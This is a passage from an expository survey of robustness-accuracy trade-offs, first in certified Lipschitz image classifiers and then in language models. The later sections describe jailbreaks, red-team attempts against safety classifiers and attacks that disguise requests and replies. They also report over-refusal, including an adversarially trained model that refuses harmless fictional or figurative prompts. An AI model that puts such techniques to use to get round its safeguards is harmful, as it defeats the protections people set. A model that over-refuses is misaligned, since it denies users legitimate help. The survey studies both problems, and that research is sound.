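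Among networks trained without synthetic images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest perturbation budget but the lowest standard accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, enlarging it from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved every accuracy figure.

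Adding synthetic images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter network raised its standard accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points, with the same limit on $L$ and the same form of proof. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported gains of up to 8.5 points in certified accuracy from adding both capacity and synthetic images.

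ImageNet is much harder for these networks. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, apparently the first to give guarantees on ImageNet that are certain rather than probabilistic. Neither LipNeXt network below was trained on synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | Budget | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
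| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with synthetic pictures | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a budget of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has less than a twentieth of its parameters and was trained partly on synthetic images. Its lead is larger at a budget of 1. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget, and standard accuracy is 16 points lower in the network for the larger budget. Both networks have the same size and the same limit on $L$, so the loss comes from requiring a larger certified radius.

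Larger Lipschitz networks are still more accurate on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes with a perturbation budget of 1, making the network four times as wide raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped up to about 32 layers but helped little beyond 64. Lipschitz networks may in principle be able to represent accurate classifiers, but networks of the sizes tested had not reached the limit of their accuracy.

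### Separating the constraint, the proof and the data

The limit on $L$ alone seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert's network lost about one point to the limit when they trained it for accuracy. These ImageNet results include no comparable test, because all of the networks were trained for large margins.

To isolate the effect of requiring a proof of robustness, we can compare these networks with a robust model without a proof, at the same norm and budget. Chiron and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. It has 87.0% standard and 61.9% robust accuracy, compared with 93% and almost zero for an ordinary ResNet-18, so adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by about 6 points. The Lipschitz network with $L = 32$ has nearly the same standard accuracy as the adversarially trained model, but its robust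 accuracy is 20 points lower. With LiST and an offset of 3, robust accuracy reaches 53.0%, which is still 9 points below the adversarially trained model, and standard accuracy is 10 points below it.

A likely explanation for these differences is that adversarial training makes a network smooth only near the data, whereas a global $L$ limits its steepness everywhere. Loose certificates cannot explain them, since the tests used attacks on every network. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Lipschitz networks have a different internal design and were not trained against attacks. The leaderboard models in Bunzel's comparison at this norm and budget do better still, averaging 76.4% robust accuracy, but some of them are much larger.

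The certificates are also loose in some cases. The network with $L = 128$ withstood attacks at a budget of 0.5 on a third of the pictures, but its certificates covered fewer than 1% of them at a budget less than a third as large. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grew with the budget. Attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so part of such a gap may come from overestimating accuracy under attack.

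Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If the noise has standard deviation 1/8 and the top two classes receive 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.16. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing still gives a transformed version of the vote shares a Lipschitz constant of one divided by the noise's standard deviation. The guarantee is only probabilistic and can take thousands of runs of the network per picture.

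A strict proof must also allow for rounding, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, even though attacks within that budget succeeded. They add that LipNeXt trains with reduced precision, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic as well as the theory. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives certificates that account for rounding. These certificates lowered certified accuracy only slightly on every dataset tested except CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but measurements before deployment could recover most of it.

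Data and network size account for much of the remaining loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, Prach and Lampert's network had to drop to 76.8% standard accuracy to certify 61.7% of pictures, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% with 92.7% standard accuracy. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's standard accuracy of 57.0% is far below the 82.6% of the median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. Synthetic pictures raised BRONet's standard and certified accuracy there by about 3 points each, and LipNeXt was still improving as it got wider, so some of that gap is probably avoidable too.

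## Does the trade-off hold for language models?

Nearly every experiment so far used an image classifier. A language model reads a prompt and writes a reply, and the adversary usually wants it to answer a request it should refuse. Researchers call such an attack a jailbreak. Both the budget $\varepsilon$ and the constant $L$ are much harder to define in this setting.

### What counts as a small change to a prompt

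An adversary who alters a photograph has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as the reply is still useful. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training often alters the embeddings instead of the words, because searching for attacks made of real text usually takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The budget is then a distance between embeddings, such as 0.05 in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training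 for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). This gives a definite $\varepsilon$, but the altered embeddings generally match no real token, and most rewritten prompts lie outside the budget.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention. Each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens' own values. Suppose there are three tokens with the values $0$, $a$ and $-a$, and each weight is proportional to $e^{uv}$, where $u$ is the value of the token being updated and $v$ that of the token it draws on. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its new value is 0. If we raise its old value slightly, the weights tilt towards $a$, and the new value rises at a rate of

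$$\frac{1 + 2a^2}{3}.$$

This is 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$. No finite $L$ covers every $a$, so the robustness penalty $\varepsilon L$ is infinite.

One remedy, from *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), is to compute the attention weights from distances between tokens instead of dot products. This gives a finite constant, although Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Another remedy is to limit the size of the tokens. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the local Lipschitz constant of ordinary attention then grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens. On real text in two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew only like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, a text 100 times as long would have a constant about 3 times as large, compared with 10 times in the worst case.

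These results cover a single attention layer, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained whole language models with a known upper bound on $L$. They rescaled the attention weights, limited the size of every weight matrix and replaced the usual shortcut around each layer, which can double the constant, with a weighted average. Their larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text:

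| Upper bound on $L$ | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of $10^{264}$ also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Multiplying any realistic budget by that bound gives a useless penalty. Rescaling the scores would not help, because the margins would shrink by the same factor.

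Accurate language models may not need to be as steep as the bounds in the table. Each bound is calculated by assuming the worst case at every layer, but Newhouse and colleagues found that the largest value inside the model with a bound of $10^{264}$ was only 160 on a large batch of text, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A much smaller model, trained on Shakespeare, did well with a bound below 2. The loss of accuracy at a bound of 10 therefore comes from using this kind of proof at this scale, and better proofs might reduce it.

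Even if $L$ were small, the budget would still be a problem. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to the text by the largest distance that any token's embedding moves, and their embeddings have a length of at most 1. Any two embeddings are then at most 2 apart, so a budget of 2 covers every prompt of the same length. Replacing just one word with an unrelated one typically requires a budget of about 1.4, which is already close to that limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

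### A penalty based on the model's output

One way around the Lipschitz constant is to measure directly how much the model's output changes. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model that gives each possible answer a probability. They bound the worst-case risk at a prompt $x$ by

$$R(x) + L_D \max_{x'} D(x, x'),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted rewrites, $D$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, and $L_D$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of $D$. For 0-1 loss, $D$ can be the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers, and $L_D$ is then 1.

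This has the same form as $R + \varepsilon L$, but the risk here is not the usual one. It compares an answer drawn from the model's probabilities with the model's own most likely answer, not with the true label. If a rewrite changes the model from 95% "yes" to 95% "no", this risk is 0.05 both before and after, although the answer has reversed. The argument also works with true labels. If $y$ is the right answer to both prompts and $p(y \mid x)$ is its probability, then

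$$1 - p(y \mid x') \;\le\; 1 - p(y \mid x) + D(x, x'),$$

because total variation bounds the change in the probability of any single answer. Averaging over prompts bounds the worst-case risk of a model that samples its answers.

Hiremath and Hiremath also give a tighter bound that subtracts a term for the model's uncertainty. This bound can't hold in general, because for a model whose output never changes, it can put the worst-case risk below the standard risk.

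A smaller penalty also does not guarantee a more robust model. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, which an adversary can lower to 0.6. If the model's output is averaged equally with a coin toss between the two possible answers, these probabilities become 0.70 and 0.55. The sensitivity halves from 0.30 to 0.15, but the worst-case risk rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

Hiremath and Hiremath trained models to give consistent answers to paraphrases and to be less certain where their answers vary. On question answering, standard accuracy rose from 74.2% to 74.8% and accuracy on altered questions rose from 61.8% to 73.1%. Adversarial training gave 73.1% standard accuracy and 69.8% on altered questions. Two other tasks showed the same pattern, with adversarial training lowering standard accuracy by about one point. These results are weak evidence, because Hiremath and Hiremath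 don't name the models or datasets in their experiments, and they sampled the altered questions instead of searching for the worst case.

### A penalty for unreliable preferences

The second result gives an exact penalty, but against a different adversary. Companies often train language models on preferences, where a person or another model judges which of two replies to a prompt is better. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) ask what happens if these judgements are wrong in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*. For every pair of replies, their adversary can change the probability that the judge prefers one to the other by up to $\rho$.

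Let $h$ be the amount by which training has shifted the model towards the first reply and away from the second, relative to a reference model (measured in log probabilities). The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta h})$ if the judge prefers the first reply and $\log(1 + e^{\beta h})$ if the judge prefers the second, where $\beta$ is a fixed setting. These two losses differ by exactly $\beta h$, so moving a probability of $\rho$ to the worse outcome adds $\rho\beta|h|$. On average,

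$$\text{robust loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}|h|.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $h = 5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the penalty for that pair is 0.05. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal state the theorem for log-linear models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, but this step depends only on the form of the loss. They also assume that no preference is almost certain, and they report no experiments.

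The penalty makes the model learn less from each preference. If the judge prefers one reply to another 80% of the time, a model that minimises the ordinary loss learns a preference of 80%, while one that minimises the robust loss with $\rho = 0.1$ learns 70%. If the true preference is only 55%, the robust model learns 50%, which is no preference. This closely resembles the earlier Gaussian example, where the most robust rule shrank the large feature and dropped the weak ones.

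In actual training, the model generates the replies itself, so the penalty can become small because the replies have lost their variety. In a two-reply example by Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, the average penalty, leaving out the factor $\rho\beta$, peaks at about 0.45 and falls to 0.07 as the model comes to give nearly the same reply every time. The theorem also doesn't cover jailbreaks, since the adversary alters the training judgements and not the prompts.

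### Three costs, and a different kind of error

Without a usable $\varepsilon L$, researchers attack a model and count how often they succeed. They then measure three drawbacks of making the model robust. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often measured on XSTest, whose 250 harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Capability loss is a drop in scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics or general knowledge. The third is extra computation, either during training or for every reply.

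Capability loss, rather than over-refusal, is the closest counterpart to an image classifier's loss of standard accuracy. An image classifier's standard risk cannot exceed its worst-case risk, because both are measured on the same images. But researchers measure a language model's attack success on harmful requests and its over-refusal on harmless ones, so neither rate limits the other. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Changing the refusal threshold trades one error for the other even without an adversary.

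Over-refusal is more like the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" differs only slightly from a question about killing a person, but the right response is completely different. A model that refuses both is too insensitive to the difference. Some prompts are also ambiguous, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that models have to reason about a possible harmful meaning without letting it determine the reply.

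Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights, using other language models to judge the replies. Across the models, over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe replies to toxic prompts) were almost uncorrelated, at −0.03. On one benchmark, the results included:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts |
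|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Airavata on both counts, so a high refusal rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But this compares finished models, and better training can reduce both errors at once, so it doesn't show what happens when engineers make one model more resistant. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to each model might do much better.

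### Training against attacks

*CHASE* (2026) trained a model against an attacker that learned to rewrite harmful requests. The trained model still answered more than 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts in factual categories, but it refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy, or were framed as a game or story. It answered only 6 of the 25 figurative-language prompts. Jailbreaks often use fictional framing, so this framing predicted attacks in the training data, and the model had evidently learned to treat it as a warning sign even in harmless requests.

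Better training examples can apparently reduce this trade-off. *AdvChain* (2025) trained two reasoning models on examples in which the model hesitates needlessly and then corrects itself. These models refused far fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training. Five of their six scores on three mathematics and programming tests fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points, and the other rose by 0.6. The largest fall, on the 30-question AIME 2024 competition, amounts to less than one question on average.

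Adversarial training usually also includes a term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, much as robust self-training keeps an image classifier close to an ordinary one. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) compares whole output distributions in this term, because earlier research found that doing so keeps models more useful.

### Classifiers around the model

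Engineers can instead leave the language model unchanged and add a classifier that blocks dangerous exchanges. This need not lower the quality of the replies that get through, so the main drawbacks are extra refusals and computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that added 23.7% to the computation for each reply and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations.

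Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared a version of that system with three newer ones. Paid testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

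| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

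The probe in the last system is a linear classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, so it needs almost no extra computation. It makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Robust and ordinary image classifiers can complement each other similarly.

The last system is better than the first by every measure, so much of the original trade-off was avoidable. The gain in robustness is less certain than the other improvements. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the testers' rewards along the way.

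A refusal rate that is low on average can still burden some users. At a rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes. Many of the mistakes would probably affect people with legitimate scientific questions, which the probe flagged more often than the separate classifiers did.

Jailbreaking a language model can also make its answers less accurate, a drawback for the attacker that has no counterpart in attacks on images. Two attacks that disguised the request and the reply lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce a much worse answer than an unprotected model would give. But one attack lowered accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that attackers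 could find disguises that do less damage.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on adversarially trained text classifiers from the Pythia family of language models. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training (between 2.6 and 6 times, given the uncertainty). The computation for ordinary training grows faster, so in these data adversarial training needs relatively less computation as models get larger. However, the 10% target assumes an attack of fixed strength, and Canale notes that in the original study extra computation helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training.

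Size without adversarial training helps less reliably. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) attacked Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more resources to attack, but they were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit depended on the attack. Capability loss may shrink with model size. Canale cites earlier research in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. That training aimed at general helpfulness and harmlessness, so training for robustness to a determined adversary could reduce capability more.

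A reasoning model can also use more computation on each reply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that this improved robustness without any training against particular attacks, although an attacker can try to make the model reason too little or unproductively. The benefit seems to depend on the task. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), longer reasoning helped most of the open-source models protect secret text in their prompts but did not significantly change their resistance to harmful requests. Where longer reasoning helps, every reply requires the extra computation, whereas most of the computation for adversarial training is done once.
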